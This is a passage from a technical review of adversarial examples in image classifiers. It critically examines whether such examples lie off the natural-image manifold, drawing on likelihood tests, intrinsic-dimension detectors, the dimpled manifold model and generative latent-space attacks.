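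For a ResNet18, they found such a camera change for 71% of the images, with an average size of 1.83% of the camera's range. Lighting changes worked on 42% of images but had to be larger, 6.52% on average. The vision transformers they tested, a different type of network, were easier to fool with camera changes, which worked on 85–86% of images.

These rates are far higher than on Squiggles, but the networks were also much less accurate. The ResNet18 recognised only 75% of new images of the objects it had trained on. If a network misclassifies a quarter of all views and the mistakes are scattered, as Madan and colleagues found, a correctly classified view will often have a misclassified one nearby. This fits the view that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors. The object, and therefore its label, is the same in every image, although a person might also fail to recognise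 it from some angles.

The changes to the camera settings are small, but the resulting changes to the pixels may not be. Moving a sharp edge sideways by one pixel can change the pixel values along it by nearly their full range, so a camera shift that people hardly notice may change the image more than an ordinary δ does. The results therefore don't show that on-manifold adversarial examples exist within the usual pixel limits.

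Madan and colleagues also tested ImageNet photographs, using a model that predicts how a scene would look from a slightly different position. They found views that fooled a ResNet18 and CLIP, OpenAI's model trained on images and text, but they could not be sure that the predicted views belonged to the ImageNet distribution. The same doubt applies to attacks that use other learned manifolds. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that approximately on-manifold examples fooled networks more often than off-manifold ones on real image sets, the reverse of the result on Squiggles. Without the true manifold, it is hard to tell whether photographs differ from Squiggles in this way or whether the approximation allowed some of the attacks to leave the manifold.

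## Measurements of density, distance and dimension on real images

Nobody can compute how far a photograph is from the true image manifold, so researchers measure substitutes. On FONTS, Stutz and colleagues could search for the closest image their program could draw. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, researchers have used the likelihood of an image under a generative model, its distances to other images, the output surface of an autoencoder, and the regions a classifier assigns to each class. These measures can disagree, and some of them don't describe pixel space.

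### Likelihood under PixelCNN

If natural images lie near a thin surface, an image that has left the surface should be improbable. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, tested this with PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts an image one value at a time, row by row, from the values before it. Multiplying the predictions gives the probability of the whole image:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_D | x₁, …, x_{D−1})

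A PixelCNN trained on clean CIFAR-10 images scored test images that had been altered to fool a ResNet. The alterations changed each pixel value by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

To turn the likelihood into a test, they ranked each new image among N training images. If T of the training images are no more probable than the new image, its p-value is

p = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

An image with a higher likelihood than only 499 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images has a p-value of 0.01. The p-values of clean test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. Adversarial images had systematically lower likelihoods. The difference was largest for the single-step attack and PGD, and smaller but still clear for DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which look for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier.

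Song and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples mostly lie in low-probability regions and fool classifiers mainly for that reason. Their control experiment supports the claim about probability, but not the claim that low probability causes the errors. Random noise within the same perturbation limit also lowered the likelihood, yet the ResNet still classified 87% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 92% of clean images and none of the PGD images.

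Noise lowers the likelihood so much because no model can predict random noise. A whole number drawn at random from −8 to 8 has 17 possible values, so recording it takes about log₂ 17 ≈ 4.1 bits. The PixelCNN models of that time needed only about 3 bits per value for a clean CIFAR-10 photograph. A noisy image therefore takes about one extra bit for each of its 3072 values, which lowers its probability by a factor of roughly 2^3000. A test this sensitive to fine texture will detect almost any disturbance, whether or not it fools a classifier.

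An image with a high likelihood isn't necessarily natural either. PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from its neighbours, so it can give a smooth, simple picture a higher likelihood than a detailed photograph. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2018 that PixelCNNs and other generative models trained on CIFAR-10 gave pictures of house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 photographs. Song and colleagues note that their test easily detects perturbations that lower an image's probability, but not ones that raise it.

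In many dimensions, even the image with the highest density can be unlike nearly all the others. Suppose that each of 3072 values independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest where every value is 0, but nearly all samples lie about √3072 ≈ 55 from that point. Likelihood also can't distinguish an image off the manifold from a rare photograph on it.

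### An attack on the purifier

Song and colleagues also used PixelCNN for purification. Their method, PixelDefend, replaces the values in an image one at a time, choosing the most probable value under PixelCNN within 16 brightness steps of the original. For an ordinary ResNet on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under the strongest of their attacks from 0% to 46%, when the attack could change each value by at most 8 brightness steps. They warn that a purifier allowed to change images too much would turn every image into the single most probable one.

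They also tried to attack the purifier and the classifier together, but the gradient vanished as it passed back through the long chain of predictions, and the attack returned the original images unchanged. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) avoided this problem by running the purifier normally but computing the gradient as if it returned its input unchanged. This attack reduced the accuracy to 9% at the same limit. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

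Moving an image towards higher likelihood therefore doesn't remove every small adversarial perturbation, but the images that remain adversarial may still lie off the manifold. In a test on ten images, Song and colleagues found that purification raised the likelihood of adversarial images, but not to the level of clean photographs.

### Dimension around a point

Likelihood requires a trained generative model, but the measure in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) requires only a batch of normal images. Ma, Li and colleagues applied Levina and Bickel's nearest-neighbour estimator to one point at a time and called the result the point's local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). The estimate is low if the distances from the point to its nearest normal images differ a lot, and high if they are nearly equal.

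Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have a high LID because an attacker can change every pixel and so move the image off the low-dimensional surface. But a point off the surface can have a high LID even when the data around it are low-dimensional. For example, in a line of data points spaced one unit apart, a point has its 20 nearest neighbours at distances of 1, 1, 2, 2 and so on up to 10, 10, which gives an LID of 1.3. If the point moves 10 units perpendicular to the line, the same neighbours are between 10.0 and 14.1 units away. Its LID rises to 5.1, although the data still form a line.

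If the point moves only one unit off the line, the LID is 1.4, barely higher than before. LID therefore responds to a point's distance from the data only when that distance is large compared with the spacing of the point's neighbours. An adversarial perturbation of a photograph is far shorter than the distance to the nearest other photograph in a small batch, so we wouldn't expect it to change the LID much in pixel space.

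Ma and colleagues computed distances at every layer of a 12-layer network for CIFAR-10, from the pixels to the final output, using batches of 100 images and 20 neighbours. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, adversarial images became distinguishable only in the fully connected layers near the end, and the difference was largest at the output. The increase in local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) therefore describes how the classifier processes adversarial images, and doesn't show that these images are far from the manifold in pixel space.

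Ma and colleagues then trained a detector on the LID values from all layers. They measured its success by AUC, the probability that it scores a random adversarial image higher than a random normal one, so guessing gives 50%. On CIFAR-10, it reached 98.9% against Carlini and Wagner's attack and 82.4% against the single-step attack. Unlike PixelDefend's likelihood test, the detector treated images as normal when they contained random noise the size of an adversarial perturbation, and it could still pick out the adversarial images. But an adversarial perturbation changes the network's output by definition, while random noise usually doesn't, so activations near the output should differ between the two whether or not adversarial images lie on the manifold.

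### Detectors and adaptive attacks

A detector trained on one attack can fail on another if it relies on a property that the second attack reverses. Ma and colleagues tested an older detector that randomly switches off some of a network's units and measures how much the network's predictions vary. They trained it on the single-step attack and tested it on an attack that always takes 50 steps. Its AUC was 2.65%, so it almost always rated the adversarial image as less suspicious than the normal one. They suggest that the 50 steps move an image far past the decision boundary, where the network's predictions vary even less than on a normal image. The LID detector, trained the same way, still reached 91.6%.

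Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found that LID was ineffective for adversarial examples made on a different network. They also found limitations when they varied how confidently the adversarial examples fooled the classifier.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten detectors they tested, drawn from seven papers, by building the detector into the attack's objective. Many of the detectors also missed adversarial examples from an attacker who knew nothing about them. One detector, from *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, is based on the premise that adversarial images lie off the manifold, and measures how densely normal examples surround an image's activations. It became much less effective when the attacker also aimed for a high density. Carlini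 and Wagner conclude that the properties researchers had believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples are not.

A difference between clean images and the output of one attack doesn't show that all adversarial examples differ from clean images, because an attacker who doesn't need to avoid a detector has no reason to look for images that pass it. Proving that all adversarial examples have low density would require ruling out every possible search, and one successful adaptive attack is enough to refute the claim. However, such an attack only finds images that look normal by the detector's measure, and these may still lie off the manifold if that measure is a poor guide to it.

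A failed adaptive attack is weak evidence that a method is hard to fool, because the search may have been poor. Ma and colleagues added LID to the objective of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which then failed on 95.7% to 100% of images across three datasets. But an image's nearest neighbours can change abruptly as the image changes, so the gradient of LID is an unreliable guide for the search. Song and colleagues had also taken their attack's failure as a sign that PixelDefend was hard to fool, but it failed because of a gradient problem that other researchers could avoid.

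### Embeddings of vision-language models

*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar measurements to models trained on both images and text, including CLIP. These models turn an image into an embedding, a vector they can compare with a caption's embedding. GeoDetect scores an image by its LID, by the average distance from its embedding to the nearest clean embeddings, or by one of two measures of how well the embedding fits the distribution of clean embeddings.

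Hasanebrahimi and colleagues argue that attacks push embeddings off the manifold of clean embeddings. In CLIP, adversarial embeddings varied more in directions where clean ones hardly vary. The ten main directions of the clean embeddings also reproduced adversarial embeddings less accurately than clean ones. Their theoretical argument is less informative because it assumes an attacker who moves the embeddings as far as possible from the clean distribution. The attacks in their experiments also target the embeddings directly, so it isn't surprising that they produce unusual embeddings.

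When the attacker did not adapt to the detector, the AUC was often close to 100%. In the adaptive test, the attacker also tried to lower the detector's score, using a different batch of clean images from the detector's. The table shows the AUC on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, for attacks on the image alone.

| Model | Average distance, ordinary attack | Average distance, adaptive attack | LID, ordinary attack | LID, adaptive attack |
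| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 version | 99.99% | 67.82% | 98.45% | 83.81% |
| CLIP, transformer version | 100% | 61.16% | 99.37% | 31.56% |
| ALBEF | 99.75% | 51.38% | 94.99% | 71.78% |
| TCL | 96.10% | 51.27% | 90.88% | 77.15% |

GeoDetect's distance score fell almost to chance on ALBEF and TCL under adaptive attacks, so Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' description of GeoDetect as robust to such attacks is hard to accept for that score. On the transformer version of CLIP, adversarial images usually had a lower LID than clean ones. LID did better on COCO, a second set of captioned photographs, with an AUC between 83.8% and 93.1% under the same kind of attack.

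Even a perfect detector of this kind would not show where the images lie in pixel space. An encoder reduces about 150,000 pixel values to a much shorter vector, so many different images have nearly the same embedding. An image could therefore leave the image manifold without its embedding looking unusual. A small error in the encoder could also give an ordinary photograph an unusual embedding. Training a different encoder on the same photographs would produce a different embedding manifold.

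### Boundaries that cling to the image manifold

Shamir and colleagues work in pixel space and start from the classifier's decision boundary. In their dimpled manifold model, images are points on a sheet in a room, with cats and bowls of guacamole scattered across it. They claim that a network learns a boundary that lies almost flat against the sheet, with shallow dents that pass just below the cats and just above the guacamole. It could instead have separated the two classes with walls that cut through the sheet. The network labels everything above the boundary "cat" and everything below it "guacamole", so an attacker can change a cat image's label to "guacamole" by moving the image a short way straight down, even though no real guacamole is nearby.

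"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" describes two phases of training. In the first, the decision boundary quickly moves close to the image manifold. In the second, dents slowly form in the boundary around the training images. Training evaluates the network only on the manifold, so it doesn't constrain the network's scores off the manifold. If the score changes steeply with distance from the manifold, a very shallow dent is enough to put an image on the correct side of the boundary.

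Shamir and colleagues observed this in two and three dimensions by training a small network on points along a line or on a flat sheet. For a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, they measured only the average distance from the test images to the boundary, which fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. This agrees with the dimpled manifold model, but a boundary made of many closely spaced surfaces would also be close to every image, and the distance was already small before training.

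The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues can also be explained with this model. Suppose that the first network's boundary runs a distance ε below a cat image. The attack moves the image down by 2ε, to a point ε below the boundary, and the researchers label it "guacamole". A new network whose boundary stays close to the altered images must place that boundary above the altered cat. If it leaves the same gap of ε, its boundary ends up where the first one was, and the original cat is on the correct side.

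Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations are hard to reconcile with this explanation, because they also moved images across the first network's boundary, yet a new network trained on the perturbed images learned almost nothing about the true classes. An image manifold has thousands of directions at right angles to it, rather than the single one that a sheet in a room has, so two networks' boundaries may not run close to the manifold on the same side. Shamir and colleagues say their model doesn't yet explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

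Shamir and colleagues also argue that perturbations look like noise because they are almost perpendicular to the manifold of natural images. The panda's perturbation looks like noise partly for a simpler reason. An attack with an L∞ limit takes the sign of the gradient, so it changes almost every pixel by the same amount, including background pixels that hardly affect the classifier. Shamir and colleagues point out that an L2 attack keeps the gradient's proportions and that its perturbations follow the outline of the object.

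### Tangent directions from an autoencoder

To test the model on real images, Shamir and colleagues used an autoencoder's output surface in place of the manifold. They encoded an image x into a code of k numbers and decoded it into a similar image x′. Then they changed one code value slightly, decoded again and recorded how the output changed. Repeating this for all k values gave k directions along the surface. They used the space spanned by these directions as the tangent space at x.

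They attacked ordinary classifiers with PGD and split each perturbation into tangent and normal components. They also ran PGD with every step confined to the tangent space, and separately with every step perpendicular to it. The table shows approximate shares of squared length, converted from their average length ratios, alongside the shares expected for a random direction.

| Measurement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
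| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code length k | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Tangent share of a random direction, k/D | 2.0% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Tangent share of ordinary PGD perturbations | 7.4% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| Average L2 length of tangent-only perturbations | 3.68 | 1.87 | 0.849 |
| Tangent-only length relative to ordinary PGD | 3.6 times | 6.2 times | 5.7 times |
| Ratio expected if the gradient were random | 7.0 times | 4.9 times | 6.5 times |
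| Normal-only length relative to ordinary PGD | 1.03 times | 1.01 times | 1.02 times |

More than 90% of the squared length of an ordinary adversarial perturbation is normal to the estimated manifold on all three datasets, but this would also be true of random noise. The share that lies in the tangent space is slightly below the chance level on CIFAR-10, about 1.4 times chance on ImageNet, and more than three times chance on MNIST. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge the low normal-to-tangent ratio on MNIST and suggest that it arises because even a linear classifier can classify these digits well.

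The perturbation lengths seem to be separate evidence, but they mostly follow from the directions. For a score that is linear near x with gradient g, the shortest perturbation has a length proportional to 1/‖g‖, or to 1/‖g_tangent‖ if it must stay in the tangent space. The ratio of the two lengths is

‖g‖ / ‖g_tangent‖ = 1 / √(tangent share)

The shares in the table predict ratios of 3.7, 5.6 and 5.5, close to the measured 3.6, 6.2 and 5.7. An attacker confined to the manifold needs a longer perturbation mainly because few directions run along it. Even if a classifier's gradient were unrelated to the manifold, tangent perturbations would have to be five to seven times as long as unrestricted ones.

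The same reasoning applies to their finding that adding only the tangent component of a perturbation to an image produced 8%, 4% and 2% of the full change in the classifier's scores on the three datasets. For a linear score and a perturbation that follows its gradient, this percentage equals the tangent share, which was 7.4%, 3.2% and 3.3%.

The estimated tangent space may also be inaccurate. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 7.88, while an ordinary adversarial perturbation was about 0.30 long. Shamir and colleagues therefore measured the surface's directions at a point about 26 times farther from the image than the adversarial example was. On ImageNet, the ratio was about 260. If the surface bends between x′ and x, the tangent space at x will differ from the one they measured at x′. They also trained the CIFAR-10 autoencoder only on planes and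 cars, and the ImageNet one only on goldfish and white sharks.

The tangent components look meaningful. In an attack that changed an 8 to a 2, the tangent component darkened the parts of the 8 that close its two loops, and in an attack that changed a plane to a ship, it coloured the grass blue. This suggests that the autoencoder found at least some of the ways real images vary. But an MNIST perturbation of length 3.68 can visibly alter part of a digit, so some of the successful tangent attacks may have changed the true label.

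Leaving the manifold also can't account for every adversarial example, because Stutz and colleagues found some on it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) raise this objection to manifold-based theories in general in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. The dimpled manifold model can allow for these examples, since the decision boundary has to cross the manifold somewhere between images of a cat and images of a bowl of guacamole. But its simple explanation of why adversarial examples are so close to natural images applies only to those off the manifold.

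### The regions that a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues look at all the images that a network confidently assigns to a class, most of which are not photographs. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for class c:

{ x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c. To draw samples from the set, they start with an image of random noise in which every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. They change it step by step to raise the class probability, keep the pixel values between 0 and 1, and stop once the probability passes 0.9.

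They measure the spread of the samples by the participation ratio. Let λ₁ to λ_D be the variances of the samples along their principal directions. The participation ratio is

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If one direction has a variance of 100 and 100 others have a variance of 1 each, the ratio is 200²/10,100 ≈ 4, although the samples vary in 101 directions.

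For an ordinary network that classifies 94.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, the samples for one class had a participation ratio of about 3060 out of a maximum of 3072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. On ImageNet, the ratio for a ResNet-50 was above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. CLIP gave similarly high ratios, even when Salvatore and colleagues replaced the description of a scene with a meaningless string of letters.

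Salvatore and colleagues call the difference exponential misalignment, because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that the "cat" region fills so much of pixel space that every image, including every photograph of a dog, is close to it. If so, more robust networks should have regions with lower participation ratios. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, but it still averaged about 250 in the most robust networks. In the few classes with the lowest ratios, some samples were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer, but in nearly all other cases the samples looked like noise.

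The participation ratio measures variance along straight axes, so it can be high for a curved surface whose intrinsic dimension d is low. For example, the 32 × 32 black images with a single white dot have two intrinsic dimensions but a participation ratio of 1023. If the network's output changes continuously with the pixels, a small enough change to any image in the network's region leaves the class probability above 0.9. The region therefore has all 3072 dimensions for every network, robust or not, but networks differ in how evenly the samples spread across them.

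To show how dimension could affect distance, Salvatore and colleagues model the region as a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre. The expected squared distance from a random point of the cube is then about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term counts the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. In each of them, the squared difference between two random pixel values averages 1/6. The second term is the remaining distance to the edge of the ellipsoid in the other d directions.

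In their simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3072 dimensions, so the distance itself fell from about 22 to about 7. A typical L∞ limit of 8/255 allows a perturbation of length at most 1.7, so even the shorter distance is too large to explain ordinary adversarial examples. Most of the fall also comes from the first term, which would be zero for every real network because its regions have all 3072 dimensions.

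The comparison of 18 networks shows only a correlation. Robust training might shrink the regions and improve robustness separately. Training a network specifically to lower the participation ratio, which was not done for any of the 18, would better test whether the ratio affects robustness. The 90% confidence threshold may also contribute to the trend. Robust networks typically give only 60–70% confidence to test images they classify correctly, so the threshold excludes many real photographs of a class from a robust network's region. Ordinary networks reach the threshold much more easily because their confidence is often at least 95%.

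Salvatore and colleagues also measured distances to the regions, mainly from random noise. These distances are upper bounds, since a gradient search may miss the closest point. They report repeating the measurement from natural images only for the truck class. Those distances were slightly shorter, and networks with larger distances from noise also tended to have larger distances from natural images.

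The starting images probably affect the participation ratio even more. Random noise has a ratio of 3072. A fragile network reaches 90% confidence after a tiny change, so the samples are almost identical to the noise images they started from, and their ratio has to be close to 3072. If the search started from photographs of other classes, tiny changes would again be enough, and the ratio would be close to that of photographs. The 3060 dimensions therefore show that an ordinary network can be pushed into any class from almost any noise image, but they don't describe the adversarial examples close to a photograph.

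## Searches for adversarial examples inside a generative model

A pixel-space search that starts from random noise usually ends at an image that still looks like noise. An attacker can avoid this by changing the latent code z of a generative model instead of the pixels, so that every candidate is an image G(z) that the generator can produce. Stutz and colleagues did this with letters and digits, using either the true decoder or a separate decoder for each class. Other researchers have applied the same method to faces, photographs and X-rays, usually with weaker safeguards against changing the image's true label.

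If the search succeeds and the true label of G(z) hasn't changed, the classifier misclassifies an image in the generator's range. This doesn't show that ordinary adversarial examples lie in that range, because the search only covers images inside it. It also doesn't show an error on the manifold of natural images unless G(z) is a natural image.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes attacks that instead use a GAN to produce a perturbation δ, which the attacker adds to an ordinary image x. The sum x + δ need not lie in the range of any generator.

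### Natural and unrestricted adversarial examples

In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) trained a generator together with an inverter, a network that estimates an image's latent code. Their search for adversarial examples starts from the estimated code of a given image.

1. Draw random vectors with lengths between r and r + Δr, and add each one to the code.
2. Decode the new codes and classify the resulting images.
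3. If the classifier gives all of them the same label as x, increase r by Δr and repeat.
4. Otherwise, return the relabelled image whose code is closest to the starting code.

The search needs only the classifier's predictions, not its gradients, but it stops as soon as the prediction changes, without checking whether the true label has changed too. Searching in random directions is also inefficient. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* instead follows the gradient in latent space and reports perceptually smaller changes. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) evolves a population of latent codes for a conditional GAN, which generates images of a requested class.

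Song, Kushman and Shu (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dropped the starting image altogether. *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (2020) restates their definition of an unrestricted adversarial example as any image x in a domain of images for which

f(x) ≠ o(x)

where f is the classifier and o(x) is the label that an oracle, in practice a group of people, would give. Song and colleagues trained a conditional GAN, chose a class, and searched for codes whose images the classifier assigned to another class. They then asked people whether the images really showed the chosen class. Since there is no original image, there is no perturbation to split into tangent and normal components.

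These images fooled networks protected by adversarial training and by certified defences, which come with a proof that no perturbation within a size limit can change the network's answer on a given image. On MNIST, the attack succeeded against two certified defences 86.6% and 88.6% of the time, judged by people's labels. The proofs still hold, because they cover only a small neighbourhood of each given image and the generated digits can lie elsewhere. These successes therefore resemble the generalisation errors that Stutz and colleagues found on the manifold.

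Human labels matter here because a conditional GAN can draw the wrong class or an ambiguous image. In *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks*, Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad (2019) asked ten people about MNIST digits made by several methods. The participants judged 85.9% of the digits from Song and colleagues' method sound, and 97.8% of those from Zhao and colleagues' method. They saw visual cues for the classifier's wrong answer in 28.2% of cases for Song's method and 5.4% for Zhao's. Dia and colleagues' own method scored 100% on every question, so the questions may not have been very demanding.

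### Pairs of latent codes

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, search for two codes at once:

maximise L( C(G(z)), C(G(z′)) ) subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + ε

Here C is the classifier and L measures how much its two outputs differ. The limit comes from a defence that replaces each input with a nearby output of the generator before classifying it, and rejects inputs farther than η from the range. Suppose a real image x is within η of the range and an attacker moves it by at most ε to x′, which the defence accepts. If the defence replaces x with G(z) and x′ with G(z′), these two generated images are at most η + ε + η apart, because G(z) is within η of x, x is within ε of x′, and x′ is within η of G(z′). Every successful attack on the defence therefore gives a pair of generated images within the limit that C classifies differently, so the defence protects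 any classifier that has no such pairs.

Jalal and colleagues extend this argument to an undefended classifier, which receives x′ directly. But the triangle inequality only limits distances, and doesn't link the classifier's label for x′ to its label for G(z′). The earlier linear classifier with weights 1 and 3 is a counterexample if the generator can produce only the points +1 and −1 on the data axis. No two nearby generator outputs get different labels, yet a perturbation of length 0.32 that leaves the axis can fool the classifier.

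A pair doesn't necessarily contain an error, either. Suppose a continuous generator can draw both men and women, and we move gradually from a code whose image the classifier labels "male" to one whose image it labels "female". The label has to switch somewhere, and the images just before and after the switch can be as similar as we like. This would happen even with a perfect classifier. The search also requires the two outputs to differ strongly, so it finds places where the classifier's confidence changes abruptly.

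The results on CelebA faces fit this description. The pairs tended to combine features of both classes, often with tiny but meaningful differences such as facial hair. The classifier gave different labels to the two images in 57% of the pairs that met the distance limit. After adversarial training on such pairs, that share fell to 22%, and the average KL divergence, a measure of how much the classifier's two outputs differ, fell from 2.47 to 0.08. The classifier had mostly become less confident about borderline faces.

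Jalal and colleagues also used latent search on real test images. They attacked Defense-GAN, which gives the classifier a GAN's reconstruction of each input. For each MNIST test digit, they looked for a nearby GAN output that would be misclassified even after reconstruction. This reduced the accuracy to 3%, whereas Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had reduced it to 55%. Because the classifier always receives a GAN output, the GAN must be able to produce misclassified images near most test digits. However, the distance limit as they write it, ‖G(z) − x‖/784 ≤ 0.0051, allows an L2 distance of 4.0, which is enough to visibly alter part of a digit.

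Finally, they used the pairs to train an MNIST classifier. They alternated one update on 50 pairs with five passes of ordinary adversarial training, about ten times. Under PGD attacks on real test digits, robust accuracy was 96.26% at an L2 limit of 1.5, compared with 89.93% for ordinary adversarial training. At a limit of 2.5, the figures were 95.21% and 76.09%.

This could mean that correcting errors on the generator's range also helps outside it. However, Jalal and colleagues suggest that the pairs only push the network out of a poor solution, after which ordinary adversarial training finds a better one. Changing the weights in some other way between rounds would test their explanation. The network's accuracy also barely falls at a limit of 2.5, which is surprising because it was trained with a limit of 1.5. PGD may have missed some perturbations that cause errors.

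### Training on latent attacks and on pixel attacks

Real photographs usually lie outside a generator's range, so Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, replaced them with similar images that a generator could produce. They trained a StyleGAN, a GAN that first turns its latent code into a set of style values, on ImageNet photographs from ten broad classes. For each of 69,480 training and 7,200 test photographs, they then searched for the most similar output, judged by LPIPS and pixel differences, and gave it the photograph's label.

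StyleGAN generated every image in the resulting collection, On-Manifold ImageNet, so every image lies in the generator's range. Lin and colleagues therefore call the manifold exact, but it is the manifold of StyleGAN outputs, not of photographs. A network trained on these outputs correctly classified 74.72% of the test outputs but only 67.21% of the original test photographs, so replacing photographs with StyleGAN outputs had changed something the network relied on.

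They trained ResNet-50 networks on pixel attacks with an L∞ limit of 4/255, on latent attacks that changed each code value by up to 0.02, or on both. They then tested the networks with 50-step versions of both attacks.

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under pixel attack | Accuracy under latent attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Pixel attacks | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
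| Latent attacks, one step | 80.77% | 0.03% | 20.19% |
| Latent attacks, five steps | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| Both, five steps each | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

Training on one kind of attack gave little protection against the other. This suggests that the errors on the generator's range are largely distinct from those just off it. Latent training failed against pixel attacks, which agrees with Stutz and colleagues' results.

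A difference in how much the two attacks changed the images could explain one of the two failures, but hardly both. A limit of 0.02 on the latent code has no fixed equivalent in pixels, so the latent attack may have changed the images more than the pixel attack did. That could explain why training on pixel attacks failed against latent attacks, but not why training on latent attacks failed against the smaller pixel attacks. If the latent attack instead made the smaller changes, size could explain only the second failure.

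The two sets of errors probably overlap a little, since pixel training raised accuracy under the latent attack from 0.26% to 7.23%. A single network trained on both attacks reduced both sets of errors, and it did almost as well against the pixel attack as the network trained on pixel attacks alone. On the original photographs, latent training again failed against pixel attacks. Accuracy was 0.35% after five-step latent training, compared with 37.32% after pixel training.

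Lin and colleagues assume that an image's true label stays the same when its latent code changes. Latent training improved accuracy on unaltered images, which would be unlikely if many of its labels had been wrong. But the test attack takes more steps than the training attacks, and some of its successes may be images in which the object has changed or become unrecognisable. In the published version of *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, the search also uses an extended latent space, in which each layer of the generator can have its own style values. StyleGAN normally gives all layers the same values, so the extended space includes images that it would not normally produce.

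### Comparing success rates

In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues ask how much of neural networks' adversarial vulnerability comes from on-manifold examples. One of their attacks encodes an image, changes the code with PGD and decodes the result, using a conditional generative model to preserve the label. The table gives the accuracy under each attack.

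| Image set and training | No attack | Pixel PGD | Latent PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST, pixel attacks | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| MNIST, latent attacks | 98.63% | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10, pixel attacks | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| CIFAR-10, latent attacks | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |

The double failure appears here too. The paper's ImageNet results are identical to those of Lin and colleagues in all but one entry, so they don't count as a replication.

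Xiao and colleagues claim that on-manifold examples succeed more often than pixel attacks against both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. For ordinary networks, this was true only on CIFAR-10, by just two percentage points. On MNIST, the pixel attack succeeded more often. On-manifold examples had a large advantage against the adversarially trained networks, but those networks had been trained on pixel attacks, one of the two kinds of attack being compared.

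The perturbation budgets aren't comparable either. On CIFAR-10, the pixel limit was 8/255 and the latent limit was 0.1, which the team chose by looking at the quality of the generated images. For a small change ζ to the code,

G(z + ζ) − G(z) ≈ Jζ

where J contains the rate at which each pixel value changes with each code value. If the decoder stretches some direction by a factor of 50, a latent step of 0.1 moves the image by 5 units, whereas a limit of 8/255 allows at most 1.7. The factor varies with the direction, the image and the decoder, so no single latent limit is equivalent to 8/255. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the generated images are not close to the originals.

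Encoding and decoding an image also changes it before any attack begins. The classifier may already misclassify some of these unperturbed reconstructions, so a fair comparison would need its accuracy on them. On-Manifold ImageNet doesn't have this problem because its images are generator outputs from the start.

### High- and low-variance directions

Xiao and colleagues' other attack caps the perturbation's L2 length in pixel space, which makes the limits comparable. For each class, they rank directions in pixel space by how much the training images vary along them, then restrict the attacker to either the highest-variance or the lowest-variance directions. They treat the high-variance directions as an approximation of the manifold.

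Attacking an ordinary CIFAR-10 network along only the 500 directions in which images vary most reduced its accuracy to 12%. An attack along the 500 directions in which they vary least reduced it to 22%, and an unrestricted attack reduced it to 5.27%. The network was thus vulnerable in both sets of directions, and somewhat more so in the high-variance ones. This is hard to explain if the decision boundary tilts only towards low-variance directions, as it did in Tanay and Griffin's overfitted linear classifiers.

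But the 500 high-variance directions approximate the manifold poorly. They span a flat space with far more dimensions than the CIFAR-10 manifold is usually estimated to have, and most combinations of them would look like smears of colour. An attack along 500 random directions would be a useful control. Such directions contain 16% of a random gradient's squared length, so even if the gradient had no relation to the data, the attack would be about 40% as strong as an unrestricted one.

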